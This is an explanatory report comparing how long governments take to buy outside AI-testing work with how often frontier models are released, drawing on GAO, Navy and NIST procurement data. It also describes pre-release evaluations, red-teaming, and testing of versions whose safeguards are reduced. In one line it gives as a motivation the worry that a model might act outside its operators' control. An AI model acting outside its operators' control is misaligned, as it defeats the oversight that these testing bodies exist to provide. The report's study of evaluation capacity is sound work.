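# Government procurement lead times and the release pace of frontier AI models

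## What do governments buy in order to test AI models, and which delays are being compared?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available when its developer releases it. Several governments now test these models, and they try to test some of them before public release. They worry that such a model might help someone make a chemical weapon or break into computer systems, or might act outside its operators' control. Government testers do part of the work themselves and buy the rest from outside firms, and buying takes time. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing new models, and testers may have only a short time with each one before its release. Because several delays overlap, it is easy to misjudge which one is holding up testing.

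### Who does the testing

In the United States, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, does this work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) listed among its June announcements Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is consistent with an executive order that, ExecutiveGov reported, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The unit's duties hardly changed with that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* both say, in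 almost the same words, that the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

Government evaluators can examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, under voluntary agreements described in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second, classified track. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough for special handling. The order invites developers to share those models with the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but it does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance.

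The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It too depends on developers' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has a stronger legal basis for testing them. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance, when the information it already holds is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access, set a deadline for it, and fine a provider that fails to comply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and whatever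 access the provider's own employees have. Article 92 does not require every model to pass an evaluation before release.

### What testing before release involves

A developer gives testers access to a model before its public release. The model usually stays on the developer's computers, and the testers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. According to Edwards, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

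The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four sorts of test. Automated question sets are the cheapest per question. A second model marks the tested model's answers against rubrics that human experts wrote. Agent tests give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers hid in a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to draw out harmful behaviour. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and without it, for instance with only an internet search.

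The institute runs these tests in tiers, and a worrying result in a light tier triggers a heavier one. In what it called its "ideal end state", it planned for the light, automated tier to take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and for the heaviest, with full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, to take several weeks. Even under that plan, testing takes time after every input has arrived.

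### What a testing body buys

Question sets, or benchmarks, are the most obvious purchase. Experts have to write the questions, and someone else has to check them. Benchmarks also go stale, because a model can learn the answers to any test that circulates widely. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, made it with CAISSI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale said the key was to use material no model had seen before. He has a commercial interest in governments wanting new tests, but tests do go stale, so a testing body has to keep buying new ones.

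Governments that buy red-teaming are paying for the time of scarce experts. The UK institute finds it more resource-intensive than automated testing and usually tries each scenario only once. A body that has one cyber expert on staff but needs ten for two weeks will look outside for the rest. Uplift studies add the cost of recruiting participants and carefully designing the comparison.

Testers also need computing power, which is easier to overlook. When the developer hosts the model, the testers still need machines for their own software and for the simulated networks that an agent attacks. When the testers hold the weights, they need hardware that can run the whole model. They also need it for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, unless they rent access from a hosting company. CAISI has assessed such models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

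Finally, governments hire suppliers to provide specialist staff who work on the testing body's own projects. The EU AI Office has sought help of this general kind. The European Commission mentions a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, with one lot (a part that bidders can win separately) for evaluating AI agents.

Governments can obtain most of these without a purchase. DualChem came out of a Collaborative Research and Development Agreement, which lets a US agency and a company do research jointly. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as the routes for outside experts. The Commission can appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly as evaluators. It can also issue one call for expressions of interest, build a standing list from the replies, and pick experts from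 that list without a further selection procedure. The Commission can still use an ordinary procurement procedure.

### What it can do with no contract at all

Governments can do a lot of testing without buying anything new if they already have the staff and computers. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes in-house teams for cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security, as well as a Frontier Assessment team that works with developers on evaluations before release and builds systems for running large tests quickly. UK AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and gives it away as open source. When a developer opens access to a new model, staff at either body can therefore run their existing tests that same week, provided they have the computing budget. They need a supplier when those tests are no longer informative, or when the work requires more people or expertise that nobody on staff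 has.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose biologists at a US testing body notice that the newest models answer nearly every question in their test set correctly, so the set no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. Nobody on staff has time to write replacements, so the body decides to buy some. Staff form a team and do market research to find out which firms could do the work and on what terms. They then estimate the cost and write a description of the job. They may also publish a draft of the solicitation, the document in which a government invites offers, and ask firms to comment on it.

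None of that counts towards the official figure. *Reducing procurement administrative lead time using modern business practices* (Wooten, 2021) set the government-wide definition in a memorandum from Michael Wooten, then head of procurement policy at the White House budget office. The official figure is the time from the day the agency issues the final solicitation to the date of award. During that time, firms send in questions, and the agency's answers sometimes force an amendment and a later due date. Once offers arrive, evaluators judge each firm's technical approach, past performance and price, and they may negotiate with some of the bidders. They write up their reasons, officials approve the choice, and a contracting officer confirms that the winner is fit to do the work.

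At that point the biologists still have no new questions. The supplier's staff need security checks, nondisclosure terms and accounts on the right systems. They have to write a first batch of questions, which the biologists have to review. Someone also has to try the batch on a model whose abilities are already known before anyone can trust scores from the new questions.

The official clock therefore leaves out time at both ends, and some of its rules matter a good deal for testing work. A standing contract is an agreement signed in advance that lets an agency order work later without a new open competition, and each such order is a task order. When the standing contract already sets the prices and nothing in the order needs negotiating, Wooten counts the order's start date as its award date, so the lead time is zero however long staff spent deciding what to order. That figure also leaves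 out the years spent competing and signing the standing contract. Being able to use contracts already in place is part of the appeal of a proposal by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu would bring in federally funded research centres to check the government's frontier-model assessments, and argues that the cost is manageable because they already work under Defense Department contracts.

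The figures can also leave out small purchases. The data in GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, cover only awards above a threshold that was then generally $250,000, because agencies did not have to record a solicitation date below it. A modest red-teaming job could easily fall below that threshold.

Sources define the term differently. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* starts the count earlier, when the contracting office accepts a purchase request that is ready to go. GAO reserves "contract award time" for a longer period that includes planning. *Procurement Administrative Lead-time*, a study of very large weapons awards, uses a separate term, Acquisition Requirements Lead Time, for the time the requesting office needs to prepare its request. Two published figures for "lead time" can therefore differ by months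 even if everyone worked at the same speed.

### The clocks

The comparison between government buying and model releases uses three periods: the procurement lead time, the release interval and the access window. Two further measures help make the comparison fair.

| Measure | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement lead time | the agency issues the solicitation | the agency awards the contract |
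| Full buying time | the need first shows in public, through market research or an advance notice | the supplier delivers the first usable work |
| Contract period | the contract takes effect | the contract ends, including any option years the government takes up |
| Release interval | a frontier model comes out | the next one comes out, from the same developer or from any developer |
| Access window | outside testers can first use a model | the developer releases it to the public, or ends the access sooner |

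Option years are extensions that the government may choose to take without a new competition.

Comparing the procurement lead time with the release interval shows how many new models come out while one award is pending, which affects whether the work will still suit the models when it is delivered. Comparing the lead time with the access window is a stricter test, because it asks whether a purchase begun on the day testers received a model could finish before the model's public release. A testing body can fail this test every time and still do well if it bought what it needed early. A multi-year contract can be used for every release during its term, so a slow award causes the most trouble the first time, and again whenever the body needs something the contract does not cover.

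### Which delay sets the date

The binding constraint is the limit whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would have made testing earlier or better, and a long delay is not necessarily that limit.

Take an invented case. On day 0 a testing body learns that a developer will release a model on day 120. A full test needs three inputs, and work on all three starts at once. The access agreement takes 20 days, a contract for outside red-teamers takes 90, and hiring a biologist with a security clearance takes 140. The full test can begin when the last input arrives:

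start = max(20, 90, 140) = day 140

The test begins on day 140, twenty days after the release. Cutting the contract from 90 days to 30 would not change that, because hiring the biologist takes 140 days. If the biologist were already on the payroll and the contract still took 90 days, the test would begin on day 90, a month before the release. The test begins only 50 days earlier, rather than the full 140, because it must still wait for the contract, the next slowest input. Cutting the contract to 30 days would then bring the start forward by another 60 days.

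Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. First, some tests need only some of the inputs. The automated question sets could run from day 20, so the slow contract and the slow hire would reduce the depth of testing without delaying the first result. That is why the definition says "earlier or better". Second, one delay can cause another. If the body cannot issue its solicitation until its budget arrives on day 60, the red-teamers come on day 150 and become the last input to arrive, although the purchase took no longer than before. Someone who looked only at the arrival dates would blame contracting for a delay that began with the wait for the budget.

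An input may also never arrive. If a developer declines to share its model before release, as Kelly reported of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain, the first number in the formula has no upper limit, and the government cannot test the model before release however much the other two improve.

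## How long do governments take to award a contract?

For American defence contracts signed between October 2018 and September 2022, official statistics give award times of less than one day, 32 days and 322 days for different kinds of purchase. The same data include a real counterpart to the 90 days that the invented testing body in the last section waited for its red-teamers.

GAO's 2024 defence audit counted the days from solicitation to signature for all 235,158 new defence contracts and orders above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 (US fiscal years end on 30 September). The dates came from the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's central record of its contracts. The system began collecting solicitation dates only in June 2018, so there is no earlier series to compare with. The median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 40 in 2020, 35 in 2021 and 32 in 2022. For awards of $50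 million or more, it rose from 185 days to 223, 250 and 255 over the same years.

The study's last year ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures predate the recent rush to buy and test AI. According to GAO's follow-up, Pentagon officials agreed in May 2024 to review lead times every quarter. In October 2024 they dropped a separate tracking tool for awards above $250 million. Staff had entered 110 awards into it in fiscal 2022, compared with 845 in the main database. The follow-up does not include new median lead times.

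### Orders and new contracts

Orders under existing contracts made up 78% of the awards in the audit, so they largely determine the overall median. Over the four years, the median was 21 days for an order, 97 for a stand-alone contract (GAO calls these definitive contracts) and 179 for a new standing contract.

Many of those orders are nothing like a testing contract. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, placed nearly a third of them, often with the help of computer automation. In almost 90% of its cases the solicitation and the signature have the same date, so roughly 51,000 of the 235,158 awards, more than a fifth, are recorded as taking no time. These awards lower the median. The 32-day figure is therefore of very little use to a testing body that has no standing contract and needs someone to write biology questions.

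The improvement over the four years also came mostly from orders. For awards under $50 million, the median time to award fell from 22 days to 18 for orders, but only from 95 to 93 for stand-alone contracts. GAO suggests that the overall fall reflects some gains in contracting efficiency, which may well be right.

About seven in ten awards worth $50 million or more were new standing contracts, and the median lead time for these contracts rose from 185 days to 300. A testing body would seldom need one so large. The median for standing contracts under $50 million was 130 days in 2022, so buyers still typically waited more than four months before they could place a first order.

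### Size, type of contract and subject

Larger awards generally take longer, as GAO's medians for the four years together show:

| Total value, including options | Stand-alone contracts: median days (number of awards) | Orders: median days (number of awards) |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $10 million | 90 (24,325) | 18 (171,234) |
| $10 million to under $50 million | 132 (2,934) | 76 (9,736) |
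| $50 million to under $250 million | 213 (796) | 134 (1,791) |
| $250 million or more | 322 (247) | 129 (311) |

The top row is the closest match for most outside testing work. Even there the buying office makes a difference: the median stand-alone contract under $10 million took the Army 64 days, the Air Force 88 and the Navy 117. (In the accessible version of the audit, the year-by-year figures for the Air Force are identical to the Navy's, evidently a copying slip, so only these pooled figures are safe for comparing the two.)

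Lead times also vary with how the government pays. Stand-alone fixed-price contracts took a median of 77 days to award, and those that reimburse the supplier's costs took 209. Part of the gap comes from size, since the cost-reimbursement contracts averaged $24.1 million and the fixed-price ones $14.2 million. Part comes from procedure, because agencies can buy commercial products with shortened steps but are not allowed to use cost reimbursement for them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how agencies buy AI for their own use, explains that officials choose a fixed price for work they can define reasonably well at the outset and cost reimbursement for work they can't yet price. A set of 600 questions with a marking guide could be bought at a fixed price. An uplift study whose design depends on pilot results is much harder to price, so it is more likely to be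 bought through cost reimbursement, which is slower.

The median lead time also differed by what was being bought. It was 25 days for information technology, 45 for professional services and 137 for research and development, and an official could plausibly classify AI testing as any of the three. These medians mix orders with new contracts in unknown proportions, so some of the gap may only reflect that offices buying computers have more standing contracts to order from. For research and development, the median was 102 days in the Navy and 247 in the Army.

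### Does competition slow things down?

The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), a briefing for Congress on when agencies may skip competition, reports that lead times over fiscal years 2019 to 2022 "averaged" 31 days for all competitive defence contracts and 322 days for high-value competitive ones. It cites the GAO audit for both numbers.

GAO's tables don't support that description. Both numbers are medians. The 31 days is for competed awards in fiscal 2022 alone (the 2019 figure was 42), including orders on which only firms already holding a standing contract could bid. The 322 days, from the bottom row of the table above, is for 247 stand-alone contracts worth $250 million or more, both competed and not competed. The jump from 31 to 322 therefore mostly reflects award size and the difference between orders and new contracts, and doesn't show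 how much time competition adds.

The difference is much smaller when competed and noncompeted awards are compared directly. In fiscal 2022, the median was 31 days for competed awards and 35 for noncompeted ones. Among stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more, competed awards took longer than noncompeted ones in fiscal 2022 (262 days against 207) but less time in fiscal 2021 (235 against 268). An agency buying from a single supplier doesn't have to compare bids, but it still has to justify the choice in writing and settle a price with a firm that knows it has no rival. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys the Navy's ships, set targets of 210 days without competition and 240 with it.

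### The time before the solicitation

All of these figures start on the day the agency issues the solicitation. Funk (2023), in *Procurement Lead Times*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, measured part of the earlier period from the files of 30 contracts and solicitations at the Army's contracting centre at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. To estimate when the contracting office had a complete request, she used the approval date of a form that officials process before a solicitation can go out.

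Her most extreme case is a contract for about $4 million. Officials approved the form in October 2019, issued the solicitation in May 2021 and signed in July 2021. The official lead time is 55 days, but the contract was signed 626 days after the form was approved. Among the 25 contracts in her sample that reached signature, the gap before solicitation ran from 14 days to 571, with a median of 34. Some of that time went on steps that federal or local rules require, such as legal review and sign-off by a senior official. After solicitation, these contracts took a median of 309 days, far longer than GAO's typical award. Both medians are calculated here from the dates she lists. Funk warns that her sample isn't representative, and it includes some very large purchases, one worth $6 billion. It does show that the time before solicitation, which the official lead time omits, can range from trivial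 to longer than everything after it.

The omission was deliberate. In August 2020, before the White House procurement office finalized the official definition, Funk interviewed the office's contact for it. The contact said that they knew about the gap, and that starting from the solicitation was the least disruptive choice across the Defense Department and easy to capture in the existing database. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a statistic that every agency has to report.

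Even Funk's longer count starts only after the office that needs the work has finished describing it, and planning can start earlier. Ross (2015), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2017 Acquisition Planning*, asked offices of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, to enter plans for every fiscal 2017 purchase above $150,000 by 31 May 2016. That was four months before the fiscal year began, so staff would have had to foresee the need for a purchase near the end of the year about sixteen months ahead.

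### Wrong and missing dates

The database's dates are also sometimes wrong. For 15 of the 25 contracts, Funk could compare the solicitation date in the contract file with the one in the federal database. The dates matched in eight, and in six the database date was later, which makes the award look quicker than it was. The file for one contract of about $10 million shows a solicitation in December 2019, and officials signed the contract 336 days later, in November 2020. The database dates the solicitation to October 2020, so the recorded lead time is 22 days. Funk suspects that staff sent the solicitation to bidders but didn't formally release it in the contract-writing software until they were ready to prepare the award.

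For orders at prices already agreed in a standing contract, the errors mostly make lead times look too long rather than too short. These orders have no solicitation of their own, but the database still has a field for the solicitation date. Of the 35 orders she checked, 15 had a blank in that field, and 16 had a date more than a year before the contracting office accepted the request, in one case 2,222 days before. Staff had probably entered the date of the standing contract.

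GAO had the same problem. Fewer than 2,000 awards, under 1% of the total, showed a lead time of five years or more. When GAO sent a sample back to the services, they reported that all or most were data-entry errors or misstated the real time. GAO therefore uses medians, which a few extreme values like the 2,222-day order barely change. Medians protect less well against many small errors in the same direction, and nobody has checked a large random sample to see how common Funk's too-late dates are.

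Even a correct lead time measures more than contracting speed, because it can include waits for funds or for the supplier. In one of Funk's files, officials finished negotiating in November 2020 and signed four months later. She attributes about 80 days of that wait to missing funds. In another, the supplier took 50 days to review and sign because it objected to three clauses.

### Newer and civilian figures

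One Navy office, the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, has published a series that runs a year past GAO's. It reports separately on the type of purchase that matters most here, a new, full competition for services with written proposals and possibly negotiation. Guarnero (2024), in *Acquisition Process from Requirement Identification to Contract Award*, noted that these competitions have historically had the longest lead times. The average time from solicitation to award was 234 days in fiscal 2018, 223 in 2019, 234 in 2020, 267 in 2021, 187 in 2022 and 224 in 2023, with no downward trend. A few very slow competitions can raise these averages, and the office buys for naval aviation, where contracts are often large.

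Fewer measured figures exist for civilian agencies such as NIST. The broadest set comes from Bloomberg Government, a data service for contractors, and its analyst Paul Murphy described it to Federal News Network in 2021. It covers about 400,000 records of new contracts at the 24 largest agencies, including defence. Contracts under $1 million took 54 days on average, and those of $100 million or more took 308. The Department of Homeland Security averaged 47 days and the US Agency for International Development 298. Commerce, NIST's parent department, is among the 24, but Murphy gave no separate figure for it, and none of the measured figures here is for NIST alone.

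Murphy also reported that the average had risen 72% in five years, while GAO's median fell 22% in four. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because Murphy excluded orders, whose dates were unreliable, and GAO found most of its improvement in orders. He also used averages, which rise when the slowest contracts take longer. GAO's figures for large awards rose too. Murphy attributed the increase to bigger contracts, protests, too few contracting staff and late congressional budgets, which squeeze a year's purchases into a few months. These are his judgments as an experienced analyst, and he did not claim to have separated their effects.

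Civilian agencies do publish planning times. The Commerce Department (2016) had a table of standard lead times in its acquisition manual, with a range of calendar days for each type and size of purchase. The Interior Business Center, which handles purchasing for its own department and other agencies, also sets lead-time goals by value and complexity. It counts from when a contracting officer accepts a complete package, with a funding document, cost estimate, description of the work and market research. Lomelin told Indian Affairs managers in *Procurement Administrative Lead Time (PALT)* that another Interior office counts the same way.

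The Marine Corps gives more useful day counts, though it is a defence body. The planning table in *Procurement Administrative Lead-time*, from Marine Corps Installations West, allows 150 days for commercial services worth up to $7 million, 240 for those worth $7 million to $10 million, and 365 for anything above $50 million, all counted from an accepted request to award. An official scheduling a mid-sized testing contract would be wise to start from 150 days and regard 90 as fast.

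### Small purchases and urgent ones

A testing body that needs only a small piece of work can avoid much of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 agencies can use simplified procedures for purchases up to $350,000, or up to $9 million for commercial products and services. The most informal kind, the micro-purchase, is limited to $15,000. None of these purchases has to meet the legal standard of full and open competition.

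A firm that already sells red-teaming to AI developers could plausibly offer it to the government as a commercial service, and then even a fairly large job might take the simplified route. An exercise built around classified information would be harder to present as a commercial service.

The Marine Corps table allows 30 days for simplified purchases between $10,000 and $250,000, and the Defense Logistics Agency's target was to make awards below the simplified limit within 100 days. Few measured times exist for such purchases because the official data exclude them. The data will exclude more purchases now that the limit has risen from $250,000 to $350,000.

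Above the limit, the rules set minimum waiting times. *Synopsis*, an older handout from the Defense Acquisition University, says noncommercial purchases require at least 15 days' public notice before the solicitation, then at least 30 days for firms to respond. The first 15 days fall outside the official lead time. These details may change, since the government has been rewriting its procurement regulation under an April 2025 executive order.

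Agencies can also skip open competition for one of seven legal reasons. In fiscal 2025, 35% of federal contract spending went through something other than full and open competition. For a testing body facing a release date, the most tempting reason is "unusual and compelling urgency". The agency has to show that the government would suffer serious injury unless it limited the number of bidders, and it must still approach as many firms as practicable. It can write its justification after the award. The contract can normally last no more than a year.

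After a tornado in Kentucky, the Army Corps of Engineers gave a 100-day debris clean-up contract to a single firm, and competitors sued. The Corps had put on record that a full competition would take six to nine months and that even the quickest form of competition would take at least 30 days. The court upheld the award. The Corps had reason to make competition look slow, but six to nine months is in line with the Navy office's averages. The release of a new AI model may not count as this kind of urgency, because everyone in the field expects more models, whereas a tornado comes without notice.

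### Protests

A losing bidder can delay a contract by challenging the award. When a firm protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an automatic stay generally bars the agency from awarding the contract or letting work begin until the case ends. GAO has 100 days to decide, and it met that deadline in every case in fiscal 2025 (GAO, 2025).

The stay applies only if the protester meets certain conditions, including a filing deadline. In a case over military satellite terminals, the protester did not file within five days of the Air Force explaining its decision, so the winner kept working while GAO considered the complaint. A firm can also go to the US Court of Federal Claims, even after losing at GAO. The court has no automatic stay, and cases there often take longer.

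A protest that lasts the full 100 days more than doubles the wait for a contract that took 90 days to award, but the official statistics may not show the delay. Recorded lead time ends at the award, so it includes delays from protests filed before the award but not after, even though a later protest may keep the supplier from starting work.

The 100 days also covers only the time to a decision. In fiscal 2025, protesters won 53 of the 380 cases that GAO decided on the merits (14%), and after a win the agency usually has to redo part of the evaluation. Far more cases never reach such a decision, often because the agency chooses to correct something itself. Counting both wins and these corrections, protesters got some relief in 52% of cases. Murphy mentioned an extreme example, in which a set of protests delayed the award of one large technology contract, Encore III, by more than 1,000 days.

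But protests are rare. GAO received 1,658 cases from across the whole government in fiscal 2022, when the Defense Department alone made 57,081 awards above $250,000. Even if every case had concerned defence, that would be fewer than three for every hundred of those awards. Murphy thought firms are more likely to protest contracts that are larger and matter more to them, so a small testing contract probably faces a below-average risk of protest.

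### Europe and Britain

European statistics measure award times from a later starting point than American ones. The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard, which grades member states' procurement, measures "decision speed" from the deadline for offers to the award. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that the average wait, measured in a similar way, had grown from about two months in 2011 to about three in 2021. Comparing this with a US lead time requires adding the bidding period, which under the EU's 2014 procurement directive is at least 35 days in an open procedure, or 30 when firms can bid electronically, with a shorter limit for urgent cases. The European average is therefore roughly four months from the call for tenders to the award.

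After choosing a winner, the buyer must wait at least 10 days before signing, if it notified the bidders electronically, so that losers can object. This standstill serves part of the same purpose as the American stay, but it applies whether or not anyone complains. The directive binds national authorities, whereas the EU AI Office is part of the Commission and buys under the EU's own Financial Regulation. That regulation has similar steps, but the averages for member states are only a loose guide to the office's speed.

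In Britain the Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. A buyer must normally give firms at least 25 days to bid when the documents are available from the start and bids arrive electronically. That can drop to 10 days if the buyer published a suitable notice of the planned purchase between 40 days and a year earlier, or if the need is urgent. After announcing its choice, the buyer must observe a standstill of eight working days before signing, though orders under a framework (the British name for a standing contract) are exempt. These are minimums, and evaluating the bids takes additional time. Any measured average under the Act would cover little more than its first year and a half.

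### What each figure counts

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | GAO | Median of all US defence awards above $250,000, fiscal 2022; mostly orders under existing contracts | Solicitation to signature |
| 90 days | GAO | Median stand-alone defence contract of $250,000 to under $10 million, 2019–2022 | Solicitation to signature |
| 179 days | GAO | Median new standing contract for defence, all sizes, 2019–2022 | Solicitation to signature; later orders not included |
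| 255 days | GAO | Median defence award of $50 million or more, fiscal 2022 | Solicitation to signature |
| 31 and 322 days | Congressional Research Service | GAO medians, described as averages: competed awards in fiscal 2022, and stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more, competed or not | Solicitation to signature |
| 54 and 308 days | Federal News Network | Average new contract at 24 agencies, under $1 million and from $100 million; orders excluded | Solicitation to award |
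| 224 days | Guarnero | Average full competition for services at one Navy office, fiscal 2023 | Solicitation to award |
| 309 days | Funk | Median of 25 Army contracts, not a representative sample | Solicitation to award, from the contract files |
| 150 days | *Procurement Administrative Lead-time* | Marine Corps planning time for commercial services up to $7 million; not a measurement | Accepted request to award |
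| 100 days | GAO | Longest time GAO may take over a bid protest | Filing of the protest to decision |
| About three months | European Court of Auditors | Average procedure in EU member states, 2021 | Deadline for offers to award |
| 25 days plus 8 working days | UK Procurement Act 2023 | Usual legal minimums for bidding and standstill; evaluation not included | Call for tenders to deadline, then announcement to earliest signature |

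## How long have contracts for testing AI models taken?

Only one government purchase of AI testing is known to have public dates for both its solicitation and its award. NIST issued a solicitation for chemical and biological tests on 22 April 2025 and signed agreements with five firms on 14 August, a procurement lead time of 114 days. Other purchases have only one of the two dates on public record, and one of the better-known arrangements wasn't a purchase.

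American agencies announce most of their open competitions on SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities. An agency may begin with a "sources sought" notice, a form of market research in which officials describe a need and ask firms what they could offer. Agencies use a presolicitation notice to announce that a solicitation is coming and an award notice to name the winner. Commercial websites copy these notices and sometimes keep the old versions, so readers can often see when a deadline moved.

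### Chemical and biological tests

The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was looking for outside help with testing AI models by the autumn of 2024. NIST asked interested firms to reply by 13 November and listed six kinds of work, including question sets, red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies. Firms could offer to do just one of the six. They needed experience of assessing frontier models for chemical or biological risk, and technical staff with three to five years in a relevant field. NIST also urged firms that weren't registered as federal suppliers to start registering at once, because the process could take several weeks.

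The date of that notice is uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeking Sources to Develop AI Risk Assessment Tools* dates it to a Friday, and the last Friday before the deadline was 8 November, so the need was public by then at the latest. The notice probably belongs to the purchase that followed, since both had the same subject and contracting officer.

Most of the later dates come from successive versions of NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025).

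| Date | Event | Days from the solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 at the latest | NIST asks firms what they could offer | −165 |
| 2 April 2025 | NIST announces that a solicitation will follow in about seven days | −20 |
| 22 April | NIST issues the solicitation, with quotes due on 9 May | 0 |
| 29 April to 6 May | NIST answers firms' questions in three amendments | 7 to 14 |
| 9 May | The deadline for quotes passes | 17 |
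| 29 May | NIST changes the work and sets a new deadline | 37 |
| 17 June | The new deadline passes | 56 |
| 14 August | NIST signs agreements with five firms | 114 |
| 17 October | The first known order takes effect | 178 |

The agreements came 134 days after the presolicitation notice. That includes a 20-day wait for the solicitation, which NIST had expected to take a week. Counting from the market research, the process took at least 279 days, and more than half of that time passed before the official count of lead time began.

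NIST didn't publicly explain what happened between November and April, but the presidential administration changed during that time. In its market research, NIST had presented the work as a response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. NIST still went ahead with the purchase. The change of administration may have slowed the planning, or staff may have needed the five months to read the replies and describe the work.

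NIST kept labelling its notice a presolicitation after attaching the solicitation, so someone searching SAM.gov by notice type might conclude that NIST never issued one. The 114-day count starts on 22 April, when NIST posted the earliest version of the notice that mentions the attached solicitation. The date in the federal contracts database could be different, as it was for several of Funk's Army contracts.

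NIST also effectively reopened the competition twenty days after the original deadline. It changed the statement of work and the instructions to bidders, named a new contact official and asked for quotes by 17 June. An update it had posted about 15 minutes earlier still listed the old deadline. Firms that had already sent quotes presumably had to review them.

The new deadline came 39 days after the old one, which is about a third of the total lead time. If NIST had kept the original deadline and taken the same 58 days to choose its suppliers, it would have signed around 6 July. This is only a rough estimate of the delay, because NIST may have used the weeks after 9 May to read the quotes it already had, and a better description of the work may have saved time on later orders. Still, most of the 39 days seem to have been added because the government decided late what it wanted, and evaluating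 bids faster wouldn't have avoided them.

Approvals are another possible cause of delay. NIST warned in its notices that it hadn't yet secured all the approvals it needed under Executive Order 14222, which put in place the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting programme. Without them it could not make an award and might have to cancel the purchase. The warning can't be used to date the approvals, because NIST added each update at the top of the notice and left the older text as it was. Even the copy announcing the awards still includes the warning. The approvals arrived at some point before 14 August, and any wait for them may have overlapped with the evaluation of quotes, in which case it added little or no delay.

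NIST treated the testing as a commercial service, which let it use simplified procedures for a purchase of this size. The 114 days were still only slightly below GAO's 130-day median for smaller standing contracts in defence. NIST skipped some steps, but it had to answer questions, wait for quotes and compare them.

### What NIST had bought by August 2025

In its award notice, NIST named Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each firm received a basic ordering agreement, a kind of standing contract. Agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know quantities or prices, according to *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a listing by the contract-data service Federal Compass. So on 14 August NIST had approved suppliers but no new tests.

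The agreements ran for a base year, from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, with four one-year options. NIST gave a single $3 million ceiling for the "total agreement" in a notice covering all five firms, so they probably share it. Signature Science (2025) likewise said that NIST would place orders under a $3 million ceiling. However, Federal Compass lists $3 million for SecureBio's agreement alone. If each firm has its own limit, the total could be as high as $15 million.

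The difference affects how much testing NIST can order. If the ceiling is shared, spending it evenly over five years would give NIST $600,000 a year for all outside chemical and biological work. That would have to cover question sets, red-teaming and any uplift studies, which need laboratories as well as experts.

SecureBio's order is the earliest known under these agreements. A Federal Compass record made during the base year lists its value as $331,800 and its effective date as 17 October 2025, which is 64 days after the agreement and at least 343 days after NIST first made its need public. The order would use 11% of a shared ceiling. The listing has no description of the work and no delivery date, so the full buying time is at least 343 days plus the time SecureBio took to produce something usable.

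Part of the 64 days may reflect a choice to wait for the new fiscal year, which began on 1 October, rather than slow paperwork. NIST could in principle have placed an order on 18 August, but it may have had no urgent job ready, or may have needed to write the order and settle a price first.

Orders placed after 17 August 2026 depend on whether NIST exercised the first option year. An agency normally exercises an option by amending the agreement, without a new competition or solicitation, so the decision may never appear as a separate notice on SAM.gov.

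### Cyber tests under an existing contract

NIST seems to have bought cyber tests by a different route. In early 2025 it was doing market research on evaluations of models' offensive hacking abilities, with replies due by 31 January. It wanted realistic tasks that software could score automatically, and simulated networks for models to attack. For some tasks it also wanted data on how long human experts took, which provides a baseline for models' scores.

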